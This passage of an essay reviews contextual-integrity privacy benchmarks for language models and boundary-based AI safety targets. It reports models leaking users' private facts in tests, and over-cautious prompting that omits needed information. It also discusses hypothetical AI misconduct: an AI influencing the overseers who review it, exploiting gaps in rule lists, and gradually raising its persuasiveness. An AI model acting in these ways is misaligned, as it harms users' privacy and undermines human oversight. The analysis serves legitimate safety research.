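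Other benchmarks take their answer keys from the law. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) lists two of these, GoldCoin and PrivaCI-Bench, which draw on statutes such as the American health privacy rules. *Context Reasoner* (2025) trained a model to comply with the law. For CI-Bench, a set of 44,000 invented dialogues and emails, some of the researchers judged what was appropriate themselves.

A high score therefore means something different on each benchmark. It may show that a model's answers agree with a statute, with majority opinion or with a few computer scientists. None of these is the same as respecting a legitimate norm. As Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) point out in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate her privacy.

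The benchmarks also define context differently, as the computer science papers of the 2010s did. CI-Bench defines it as a domain, an intention and the details of an interaction. Mireshghallah and colleagues use a task and a recipient. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset of people's decisions about what to disclose, uses a scenario, the person's role in it and whether an AI system does the sharing. With these narrow definitions, the tester does not have to decide whether a counsellor's office belongs to education or health care, because the scenario names the recipient. But whoever labels the facts still has to decide whether a form teacher may see a mood score, and the answer may depend on whether that person has a school or a clinic in mind. The answer key therefore still depends on how the labeller individuates contexts, which users of the benchmark are unlikely to notice.

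### Facts in an assistant's memory

CIMemories tests assistants that store information about their users. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with about 147 facts each, covering money, health, legal trouble and relationships, and paired them with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease. A fact that was necessary in the message for one task could be improper in the message for another.

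The researchers needed too many labels to pay people for, so they used GPT-5. It labelled every fact ten times in the role of each of Westin's three privacy types, from fundamentalist to unconcerned. The researchers scored only the facts on which all the answers agreed. For an average task, these were about 7 facts the message needed and 84 it should have withheld. The researchers treated the other 56 or so, more than a third, as ambiguous and did not score them. These included the facts on which GPT-5 had declined to answer.

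| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The leak figures are less alarming than they look because they count the worst case. Each model wrote five messages for every task, and a fact counted as leaked if it appeared in even one message that should have left it out. Small risks add up quickly on this measure. A fact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given message would have a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, of appearing at least once in 200 messages. GPT-5 leaked 0.1 per cent of facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40, and reached 25 per cent when it did each task five times. However, someone who uses an assistant every day for years does face this kind of cumulative risk.

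Many of the leaks were obvious mistakes. One message disclosed the suspension of a nursing licence to a landlord, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. The models usually chose the right general subject but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, but also some it didn't need. Instructions to be more careful reduced leaks, but the messages also left out more of what the task required. Letting a Qwen model reason before it wrote worked better, with almost no loss of completeness.

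The key itself is open to question. Martin and Nissenbaum had found that the details of a disclosure matter much more than which of Westin's groups a person belongs to, so agreement among the three types is weak evidence of a norm, especially when one model plays all three. The original labels were never released, so Tamber and colleagues regenerated them with the newer GPT-5.5. Under the new key, a job applicant had to tell a prospective employer about a past violation involving medication records, and an employee had to mention recovery from addiction at a performance review. GPT-5.5 leaked only 2.6 per cent of facts against this key, but it was being scored against labels it had generated.

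### Asking people instead

Tamber and colleagues returned to human judgement. Three language models generated 1,350 scenarios in which an assistant searches a user's files and then sends a message, and 599 people compared two possible messages for each scenario. The participants marked any information that was leaked or missing, said which message they preferred and explained why.

In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email to a logistics officer listing the households due for extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 added the arm measurements of children in one household and the swollen legs of a mother in another. In a second scenario, a manager asks for a note to the personnel department giving only the general reason for an employee's absence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that he had moved to a safehouse under police protection. GPT-5.5 did best of the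 models tested, but leaked information in 23 per cent of its messages, or 14.5 per cent when the instructions stressed privacy. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which models leaked.

Two annotators agreed about 78 per cent of the time on whether a message leaked information. That probably overstates how far people agree in general. The annotators saw a pair of messages only if three language models had all judged that at least one message in the pair leaked, which would have removed many doubtful cases. Agreement on omissions was barely better than chance, partly because the annotators never saw the files the assistant had searched.

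The researchers then used the annotations to train a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The researchers used three ways of scoring the model's messages.

| How the score was set | Messages that leaked | Messages that omitted something needed | Messages that did neither |
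|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| Matching listed words and phrases | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| A model that had learned the annotators' labels and preferences | 28% | 62% | 26% |
| A model that read the annotations for that scenario | 29% | 51% | 33% |

The first method, taken from an earlier project called CI-RL, uses a list of phrases to reward or penalise, so a model can leak the same information by rewording a forbidden phrase. In one hotel booking, the list both rewarded and penalised "250 attendees". The first and second methods reduced leaks partly by teaching the model to leave things out. The third worked best because the scoring model was given people's reasons for objecting to a particular disclosure in a particular scenario.

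Training can make a model better at following contextual norms, and some of the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens and CIMemories. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for harmless purposes can break a model's handling of contextual privacy, so the improvement may not last. Training on annotations is also limited where the annotators disagree. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that norms "may be pluralistic, not just noisy", and that a single score can hide legitimate disagreement. They recruited only people fluent in English, so the trained model may also underweight what other users expect.

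### The same case in different words

In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, part of the LLM-CI project, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) tested whether models give the same verdict on a case when the question is rephrased, as a person who understood the case should. They gave models 6,912 vignettes about smart-home devices, such as a fitness tracker that sends its owner's heart rate to a doctor, and asked them to rate the acceptability of each on a five-point scale. They also rewrote the question in ten ways and shuffled the order of the answers. The models ran on settings that remove random variation, so any change in the verdict had to come from the wording.

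Paraphrasing the question substantially changed the answers of six of the seven models, all but GPT-4o-mini. Shuffling the answer scale changed the answers of all seven to some extent. Answers also varied with model size. Some smaller models rated it strongly unacceptable for a tracker to send heart-rate data to the owner's family in an emergency, while larger versions rated it strongly acceptable. To get usable results, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu kept only the vignettes that got the same answer on most versions of the question.

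These models were small and are now old, but later work has not resolved the concern. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) still treats unstable verdicts as a reason not to let a model decide who ought to receive a document. The largest test, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), concerns everyday morality instead of privacy. It altered the text of 2,939 stories about personal conflicts, for instance by changing the point of view, and put them to four models. About 12 per cent of verdicts flipped. Flips were most common where the blame was shared or the case was close, as when someone questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea that has made her anxious before.

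This does not prove Rule's claim that the theory gives no single answer. Rule was writing about conscientious analysts, and a model that changes its answer because "acceptable" now comes first on the list has not applied the test competently. The order of the answers gives no information about the case, unlike the place names that swayed respondents in the location survey, which gave at least some.

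Unstable verdicts can still be useful because they tend to occur in close cases. A developer could reword each case a few dozen times and have a person review those whose verdicts change. This would miss cases the model consistently gets wrong.

### The missing evaluation

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's 2025 paper asks whether any of this research tests contextual integrity at all. They take four tenets from Nissenbaum's work:

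1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
2. Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms.
3. Five parameters define a flow and the norm that governs it.
4. The evaluative step decides whether a norm, or a flow that breaks it, is ethically legitimate.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu then checked nine projects that had applied the theory to language models, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench. They found that seven specified all five parameters. Only CI-Bench satisfied the first tenet, because the others treated privacy as preventing leaks of sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or obeying the law. None satisfied the second, because all used statutes, preferences or general instructions instead of norms. None satisfied the fourth or even mentioned the evaluative step. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask researchers who borrow part of the theory to say so, instead of claiming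 to protect privacy as the theory defines it, but they do not call the work useless.

It is reasonable to ask for an evaluation of interests and values, but this step matters more in some cases than in others. It isn't needed to see that a landlord should not hear about a user's nursing licence. It matters when an information flow is new or the old norm is bad, and the assistant itself creates a new flow. CIMemories starts with 147 facts already in memory and scores only what the assistant discloses. An analyst following Nissenbaum would first ask whether a company should hold all those facts about one person, and who benefits from it.

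Adding the evaluative step would also make a benchmark much harder to build. The analyst and her colleague, who weighed the girl's safety and autonomy differently, would write different answer keys for her mood scores. The benchmarks have single right answers partly because they omit the step where Rule and Diamantis expect answers to differ. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that researchers, officials and people from industry deliberate about which norms to adopt. Such a panel could produce a better key than one model playing three characters, but its members might also disagree.

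Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, make the same complaint, that attempts to apply the theory "tend to encode fixed privacy norms" drawn from legal codes, crowds or the authors' own judgement. They give four examples of this but no count. They did survey a wider field, the protection of what users type into a chatbot, and found that more than three-quarters of 31 papers and all 11 of the publicly available tools they examined offered a method meant for every use.

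Testing against fixed norms raises the charge of conservatism again. Under an answer key based on British practice in 1860, an assistant would have lost marks for refusing to tell a landlord how his tenant voted. Majority opinion can be just as bad a guide, since norms may record what Nissenbaum calls "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". But if a company keeps the same key for ten years, its assistant cannot pass the test merely because people have got used to its leaks. A key that a new model rewrites every year offers no such protection, because that model will have learned from whatever people have since come to accept.

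Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate assistants for separate uses, and point to ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, both introduced in January 2026. Separate assistants would set the context before the user types anything. They would also let the company decide where one context ends and another begins, which was Nissenbaum's objection to treating a business model as a context. The counsellor would still have to choose between the health assistant and the school one before answering the form teacher.

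### Errors and open questions

Some failures are unrelated to the objections to the theory. In the simulated conversations of *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), language models played people who held details such as a social security number or a home address. All four models tested gave the information to the rightful recipient in every conversation, but they also gave it to the wrong person. Disclosure to the wrong person is a failure under any serious account of privacy, and better models can reduce it.

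The girl's mood scores are a different kind of problem. The people who contributed to *CIDER* all changed what they were willing to disclose from one context to another, which supports Nissenbaum. But they also differed in what they would disclose within the same context. When a model and an annotator disagree about a case like that, the disagreement counts as the model's error, even though another annotator might have agreed with the model.

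The annotators' 78 per cent agreement gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If every case divided people about 88 to 12, two people chosen at random would agree 78 per cent of the time, and a model that always sided with the majority would match any one of them 88 per cent of the time. If people were instead unanimous about some cases and evenly split on the rest, the model would match them only 78 per cent of the time. It would therefore disagree with individual users in somewhere between an eighth and a fifth of these cases. It could still score near 100 per cent on a benchmark that counts only the majority's answer or, like CIMemories, leaves out the disputed cases. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that work across several apps, scores each disclosure against "the scenario's CI norm", which treats every scenario as having exactly one norm.

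A high score is good evidence that a model will avoid disclosures that nearly everyone would condemn, at least in situations like those tested, which many models cannot yet do. It is weaker evidence that the model has understood the case. *IDP-Bench* (2026) used scenarios in which sharing one person's information also exposes someone else. Two large Qwen models scored 91 to 96 per cent on whether the sharing was appropriate, but only 61 to 73 per cent on who else it affected. A model that judges most sharing inappropriate could do well on the first question without identifying the other person affected.

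In a disputed case, the best reply may be one that few benchmarks reward. CIMemories requires the model to output only the finished message, so it cannot check with the user first. *Say Something Else* (2026) suggests another option, a less detailed reply that still satisfies the recipient. The counsellor's assistant could tell the form teacher that the girl's absence is excused and leave out the scores. If the teacher writes back to ask whether she should be worried, the assistant should refer the question to the counsellor.

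## What the objections mean for AI safety targets built on boundaries, 2022–2026

A school can correct or switch off an email assistant that tells a form teacher too much. AI safety researchers also worry about future systems that could do irreversible harm before anyone stepped in. Telling such a system to give people what they want would not make it safe, because people want incompatible things and nobody has a full list of what they want. Since 2022, some researchers have explored a narrower requirement called a boundary-based safety target, which defines safe behaviour as not crossing the boundaries of people or other agents without permission.

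Like contextual integrity, a safety target built on boundaries judges an action by what passes from one place to another and on what terms. But its main advocates want to define boundaries by cause and effect instead of by custom. If they succeeded, they might avoid the objections that contexts are vague, norms unjust and verdicts uncertain. Applying those objections here is an extrapolation, because the critics who made them weren't writing about boundaries and the advocates of boundaries weren't responding to them. Some readers of the boundary proposals did raise similar difficulties, however.

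### Skins, fences and borders

The AI researcher Andrew Critch started this line of work. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he argued that theories of rational bargaining overlook the boundaries that living systems need and maintain. He defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Not every constraint or social norm counts, because he thinks a boundary is more than the living system's own opinion.

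Norms help to maintain some of Critch's boundaries, though. In one of his examples, a woman in a happy relationship doesn't discuss it with colleagues because her culture has a norm against that. Critch describes this as an information boundary between her romantic life and her workplace. Nissenbaum would call the same rule an informational norm.

Critch first used boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. What two parties can expect from a negotiation depends on what each would get if the talks failed. Standard solutions treat this fallback as fixed, but people can change each other's fallback during the talks, for instance by making a threat that leads to an arrest. Critch argues that a fallback is stable only if something protects it, as when both sides can go home. To find the fallback, he would first ask whether a physical barrier already protects each party, then whether a convention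 does. If neither does, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which party they would be.

### Screening an inside from an outside

Critch used Markov blankets to define boundaries mathematically. A Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model of causes and effects that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* starts with a human and an environment that each influence themselves over time, and places the boundary between them. The weather, for example, affects a woman indoors through what she sees, hears and feels. Someone who already knew her state of mind and everything her senses received could not predict her next thought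 any better by also checking the weather.

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera (*V*) are the inside, and the environment (*E*) is everything outside. Between them lie the active boundary (*A*), through which the inside acts, and the passive boundary (*P*), through which it perceives. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through perception. For a single step of time, Critch measures it as

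*I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*),

where the prime marks the values at the next moment. This is the number of bits that knowledge of the environment adds to a prediction of the person's next inner state and action, for someone who already knows her present inner state, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same thing in reverse, or influence that gets out without passing through her actions. A perfect boundary has neither, but Critch expects real boundaries to be approximate.

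Suppose an implant makes the woman cheerful or gloomy according to a coin that someone tosses every minute in another building. Infiltration is one bit a minute if her mood always matches the coin, and about 0.53 bits if it matches nine times out of ten. If the implant is removed and someone telephones her with the result instead, infiltration is zero, however much the news affects her and even if the caller lies, because *P* already includes what she hears.

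Lakin links exfiltration to privacy and the absence of mind-reading. The exfiltration measure would register a brain scan that revealed a woman's thoughts, but it would give the same figure whether the scan went to her doctor or her employer, a distinction contextual integrity is meant to draw.

### A minimum for the first systems

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, proposed that an AI should plan within a formal model of the world, and that a program should check each plan against a safety specification before anyone used it. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" holds that people can find a set of features they understand, such that keeping all of them near zero would probably prevent an existential catastrophe. He was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of progress on boundaries.

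Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes a comment in which davidad says his favourite target at the time was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Davidad considered this far less ambitious than teaching a machine human values. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), which he endorsed, presents the target as a minimal morality for the first advanced systems. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, he listed three kinds of injunction he hoped to formalise: against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding them from cooperation.

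Lakin made the general case in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). A bacterium survives only if its membrane holds, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Lakin claims no more than a bare minimum, since someone whose boundary is intact may still lack many good things. A reader asked about a series of awkward cases, and davidad answered with a test. An action crosses a person's boundary if it makes a model of her as a normally bounded agent predict worse than it otherwise would, relative to the best model that lets influences cross the boundary freely. He applied it as follows:

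| Action | Does it cross the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Speech is a normal flow through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | The system needs a separate goal of providing food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Omitting a benefit has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
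| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by another party's advertisement | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency it did not corrupt |
| Showing someone the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is typical of human interactions |

These answers are mostly clear, and they show how little the target covers. Stopping an AI from starving a city by burning its farms would require another rule.

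The proposal has not become a working system. Its author later founded a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he is now a technical adviser, Nora Ammann directs the programme, and its applications focus on cybersecurity. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) gives a more general example of a safety specification, which caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

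### Targets that rest on norms

Other researchers accept social norms as the target. Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), start from the fact that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. They expect AI to vary similarly, so that a comedy-writing assistant may say things that a customer-service assistant may not. Their theory explains how people come to find behaviour appropriate, how they enforce standards by approving and disapproving of one another, and why the standards change.

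In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, from the same year, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that AI should simply satisfy human preferences. They argue that preferences capture too little of what people value, and that the theory of rational choice does not say which preferences are acceptable. They propose holding each system to standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake.

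All three objections apply to these targets almost unchanged, much as they applied to O'Neill's extension of contextual integrity beyond privacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer "general-purpose assistant" as an example of a role, but an assistant that answers questions about rashes, divorces and homework takes on many roles in an hour, and someone has to decide which standard governs each answer. Their use of negotiation provides a way to reject an unjust norm, which a description of what people find appropriate cannot do alone. But the result depends on who takes part, and people whom a norm has driven away may be absent. They also accept that people's values differ and hope to accommodate this with many systems that follow different standards, but this stops helping when one person's assistant has to deal with another's.

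Norm-based targets have a further weakness when the AI is very capable. The maker of the mood app had to wait for teachers to get used to its timer. A system that talks to millions of people every day could unintentionally change what they find appropriate much faster. If its next version then learned from their new reactions, the system would score well because people had adapted to it.

### Many boundaries at once

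A causal definition partly solves the individuation problem. Some critics of contextual integrity complained that nobody had settled what kind of thing a context is. Critch defines a boundary as a set of variables that screens off a system from its environment, so a company cannot make its business model a boundary by calling it one. Other critics complained that contexts have blurred edges. Infiltration of a boundary also comes in degrees, and someone still has to decide how much is too much, but two analysts who use the same model will calculate the same amount.

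They may not use the same model, however. In answering the awkward cases, davidad stressed that boundaries divide an abstract causal model, not physical space. Whoever builds the model chooses its variables. Scott Garrabrant, who praised Critch's post, doubted that every part of a boundary can naturally be classed as active or passive, because both sides of the boundary, or neither, may control it. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* describes a problem with things that move. If the variables are properties of small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of regions, so it cannot follow a grasshopper that may hop either way. A modeller could use variables that travel with the grasshopper, but she would then have to decide what counts as the grasshopper before finding its boundary.

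The hardest part of the problem is that one thing can lie inside several boundaries. Critch's own examples are nested, since cells make up a person, who lives behind a fence, inside a national border. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, the philosophers Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use Markov blankets to argue that the mind's boundary is also nested and sometimes extends to items in the environment. Whether a stranger who reads a woman's diary has crossed her boundary then depends on whether the diary is part of her mind.

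A participant in the discussion of Lakin's post argued that friendships, families, companies and cities all have boundaries of a sort, and wanted a formula that would naturally give individual humans most of the weight. When someone asked why the designers shouldn't set the weights by hand, the participant asked about dogs, and about people outside whichever group the designers chose to protect. Lakin had already observed that people do not value many of the possible Markov blankets. Causal structure can identify candidate boundaries, but choosing among them requires a moral judgement.

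The choice matters when the boundaries conflict. Suppose a woman wants to leave her husband, and her sister comes to the house to help. An AI that protects the household's boundary would keep the sister out, while one that protects the woman's would let her in. Both boundaries may be equally real as causal facts. The designers can tell the AI to put persons before households, and probably should, but they would be relying on a norm to choose between the two boundaries.

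Boundaries also form and fade. One reader of Critch asked how the theory would handle a baby that gradually becomes separate from its mother, a dying person who loses control over several years, and two people locked in a small closet. In reply to davidad, Evan Miyazono asked when a fetus gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. He thought culture and local law would have to settle some boundaries, such as those of property and municipalities. The individuation objection therefore applies fully to norm-based targets and partly to causal ones. It is weakest against a target that protects the bodies of living adults, because nearly everyone would agree on where those boundaries are.

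### What counts as permission

A target that forbids crossings "without permission" also needs a definition of permission, and Critch offers a causal one. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Bailey has a decision rule that produces its next inner state and action from its current inner state and perceptions. If that rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open its membrane, Critch counts a crossing but no violation.

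This excludes brute force but has trouble with deception. A participant in the discussion of Lakin's post pointed out that cells let in some viruses, just as they let in nutrients, and could not see how to tell the two apart without mentioning preferences. Similarly, a man who signs away his house because of a forged letter has followed his own decision rule throughout. Critch could perhaps handle a man who signs at gunpoint by counting a threat to cross a boundary as a violation, but that would not cover the forger, who makes no threat.

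Surgery poses the opposite problem. In 2024 davidad said that without some protocol for consent, an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour. He hoped that Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols" would solve this, but did not see how to work out the mathematics. Medicine already has a consent protocol, which requires that the patient understand the operation, know the risks and be free to refuse, and that someone else decide if she is unconscious. Critch praises the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics, as a clear account of how a powerful institution should treat people.

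A designer who takes the definition of consent from medical ethics borrows a good, entrenched norm, but this brings back the question of which context supplies the norm. If an AI is going to share the girl's mood scores, a complete causal map of her skin, senses and nervous system would not show whether it needs her permission or her parents'.

### Whose fence it is

The charge of conservatism is much weaker against causal boundaries than against norms, because nobody drew these boundaries to suit the powerful. A slave's skin screens the inside of the body from the outside as well as an owner's does, so an AI that protected bodies would protect both, even in a society whose every law and custom treated the slave as property. The same would be true in the caste village that troubled Walzer's readers.

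The charge of conservatism applies fully to the fences and borders on Critch's list. His bargaining theory looks first for existing protections, and powerful people have usually had more say in creating those. If a British landlord and his tenant fell out over a vote in 1860, each could go home, but the landlord owned both homes and could evict the tenant. An AI mediator that took existing protections as each side's fallback would give the landlord the better bargain. Someone who did not know which of the two she would be might well refuse to allow evictions over a vote. But Critch applies that test only when no barrier or convention already protects the parties, and it relies on a theory of fairness rather than on causal structure. Miyazono saw it as an advantage that developers could build systems to match the boundaries the law already protects. This would make the systems easier to deploy,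 but it would also reproduce any injustice in the law.

Even a safety target that covers only people's bodies protects them mainly against new harm. Davidad's answer about the concrete was that adding more around someone who is already effectively imprisoned makes no difference, because it creates no additional prediction error. By that reasoning, the AI would have no duty to free someone whom others had wrongly locked up, and could even thicken the walls. Van de Poel similarly objected that contextual integrity can miss a wrong that does not disrupt anything.

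Boundaries of the mind can also shift gradually, as privacy norms can. An advertisement passes davidad's test if its effect is typical of how people already influence one another. He called this a weak point because typical advertising is "already pretty bad". If an AI made its messages slightly more compelling every year, each year's messages would be close to what was typical by then, so the standard for manipulation could slip. A physical boundary such as skin does not weaken because people get used to its being crossed.

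### Quarantine

Rules about boundaries need not conflict if they only restrict what the AI does. Suppose a disease breaks out, and the authorities ask an AI to run a quarantine that would confine 1,000 people for two weeks and prevent 30 infections. An AI that must never confine anyone without consent would refuse. Refusing would not violate the boundaries of the 30 people who would be infected, since davidad does not count an omission as a crossing. The AI can obey any number of such prohibitions by doing nothing. In this form, the target gives a definite answer where Nissenbaum's evaluative step might not, though many people would think that answer is wrong.

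But the target was also meant to do some good. According to an account of davidad's plan in Lakin's compilation, the plan would probably not prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary, but would prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. An AI that has to defend boundaries must weigh the 1,000 against the 30. When a reader objected that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right, Lakin wondered whether the theory needed a rule to minimise net violations. He disliked how close that came to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total result.

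If every boundary crossing counts equally, the quarantine is unjustified even if the disease is usually fatal, because it confines 1,000 people to prevent 30 infections. It is justified if an infection counts for more than about 33 times as much as a confinement. Infiltration cannot supply that weight, because it measures how strongly the outside influences a body, not how bad the influence is. Two analysts could therefore agree on the entire causal structure and still disagree about the quarantine, so the indeterminacy objection applies to any causal target that requires an AI to protect people as well as leave them alone.

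"Doing nothing" also becomes hard to define once people depend on the system. The reader also described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until nobody can run it without help, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone starves, but no boundary has been crossed. Lakin replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be theft. This is a sensible answer, but it relies on a norm about promises. Ammann's comparison with doing nothing likewise depends on deciding which services the system owes people by default.

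### Four responses and their costs

The simplest response is a fixed minimum set of prohibitions, such as those against killing people or tampering with their brains. Diamantis proposed banning some data practices partly because bans do not change as people's habits do, and davidad observed that laws, as increasingly formal bright lines, seem to have done much to reduce bad things in human history. With such prohibitions, designers could protect every person's body without defining a household or a nation.

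A short list, however, has gaps. A reader of Lakin's post imagined that Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer without telling him. Nothing reaches Steve, so Bob hasn't crossed his boundary. The designers could add a rule against this, but the reader argued that a clever AI that already had the goal of hurting Steve would find gaps that no human had thought of. Longer lists also block useful things. To prevent manipulation, davidad suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, which would rule out most of what people use an assistant for. A minimum can still be worth having, as the law against murder is, even though it leaves many ways to ruin someone's life.

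A baseline dated before deployment would address gradual change. Suppose a regulator allows an AI's messages to be up to 20 per cent more persuasive than is typical, and they become 10 per cent more persuasive each year. If the regulator compares each year with the last, the AI never exceeds the limit, although after ten years its messages are about 2.6 times as persuasive as at the start. If the regulator compares each year with the year before deployment, the AI exceeds the limit in the second year, when its messages are 21 per cent more persuasive. Comparing the AI's effects with what would happen if it did nothing is not enough, because an AI that stopped today would leave people as it had already changed them.

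A baseline fixed at a particular date preserves whatever was wrong then. One of davidad's suggested minimums was that everyone should have the resources for at least their previous standard of living. This would guarantee a poor person very little, and a child born after deployment would have no previous standard. The regulator could reduce this problem by using the baseline only to limit what the AI may change, while leaving people free to improve on it. She would then need to tell whether a change in public opinion came from the public or from the AI.

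A named group of people could settle disputes about the baseline, the weights and the nesting of boundaries. In davidad's 2022 design, stakeholders would receive reports on a proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it, then decide whether to deploy the policy by something like a weighted majority vote. Ammann asks how to make such choices legitimate to the people they affect and how to keep them open to challenge. The AI would have one instruction to follow and people would know whom to hold responsible, though the group's decision could still be wrong.

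Members of an oversight body would bring their own interests, and somebody would have to decide who sits on it and whose vote weighs more. If the AI helped write the reports they read, it could influence the people meant to control it, so they would need independent evidence and perhaps stronger protection against persuasion than anyone else. A body with authority over every developer may not be achievable for now. Ammann reports that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind a common system of checks has become less likely.

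An AI could handle ordinary decisions and refer unclear cases to people. This suits the pattern in the earlier objections, where a few hard cases cause most of the trouble. But even a low referral rate can create a lot of work. If a system makes a million decisions a day and refers 1 per cent of them, people must settle 10,000 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers, who may start approving cases without reading them. Reviewers also never see the cases that the AI wrongly treats as clear.

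Review is too slow for some cases. While the committee considers the quarantine, the disease spreads, and the AI must either confine people or let them mix. The designers have to choose which it does until the committee decides, and if the disease spreads fast enough, that choice will determine the outcome.
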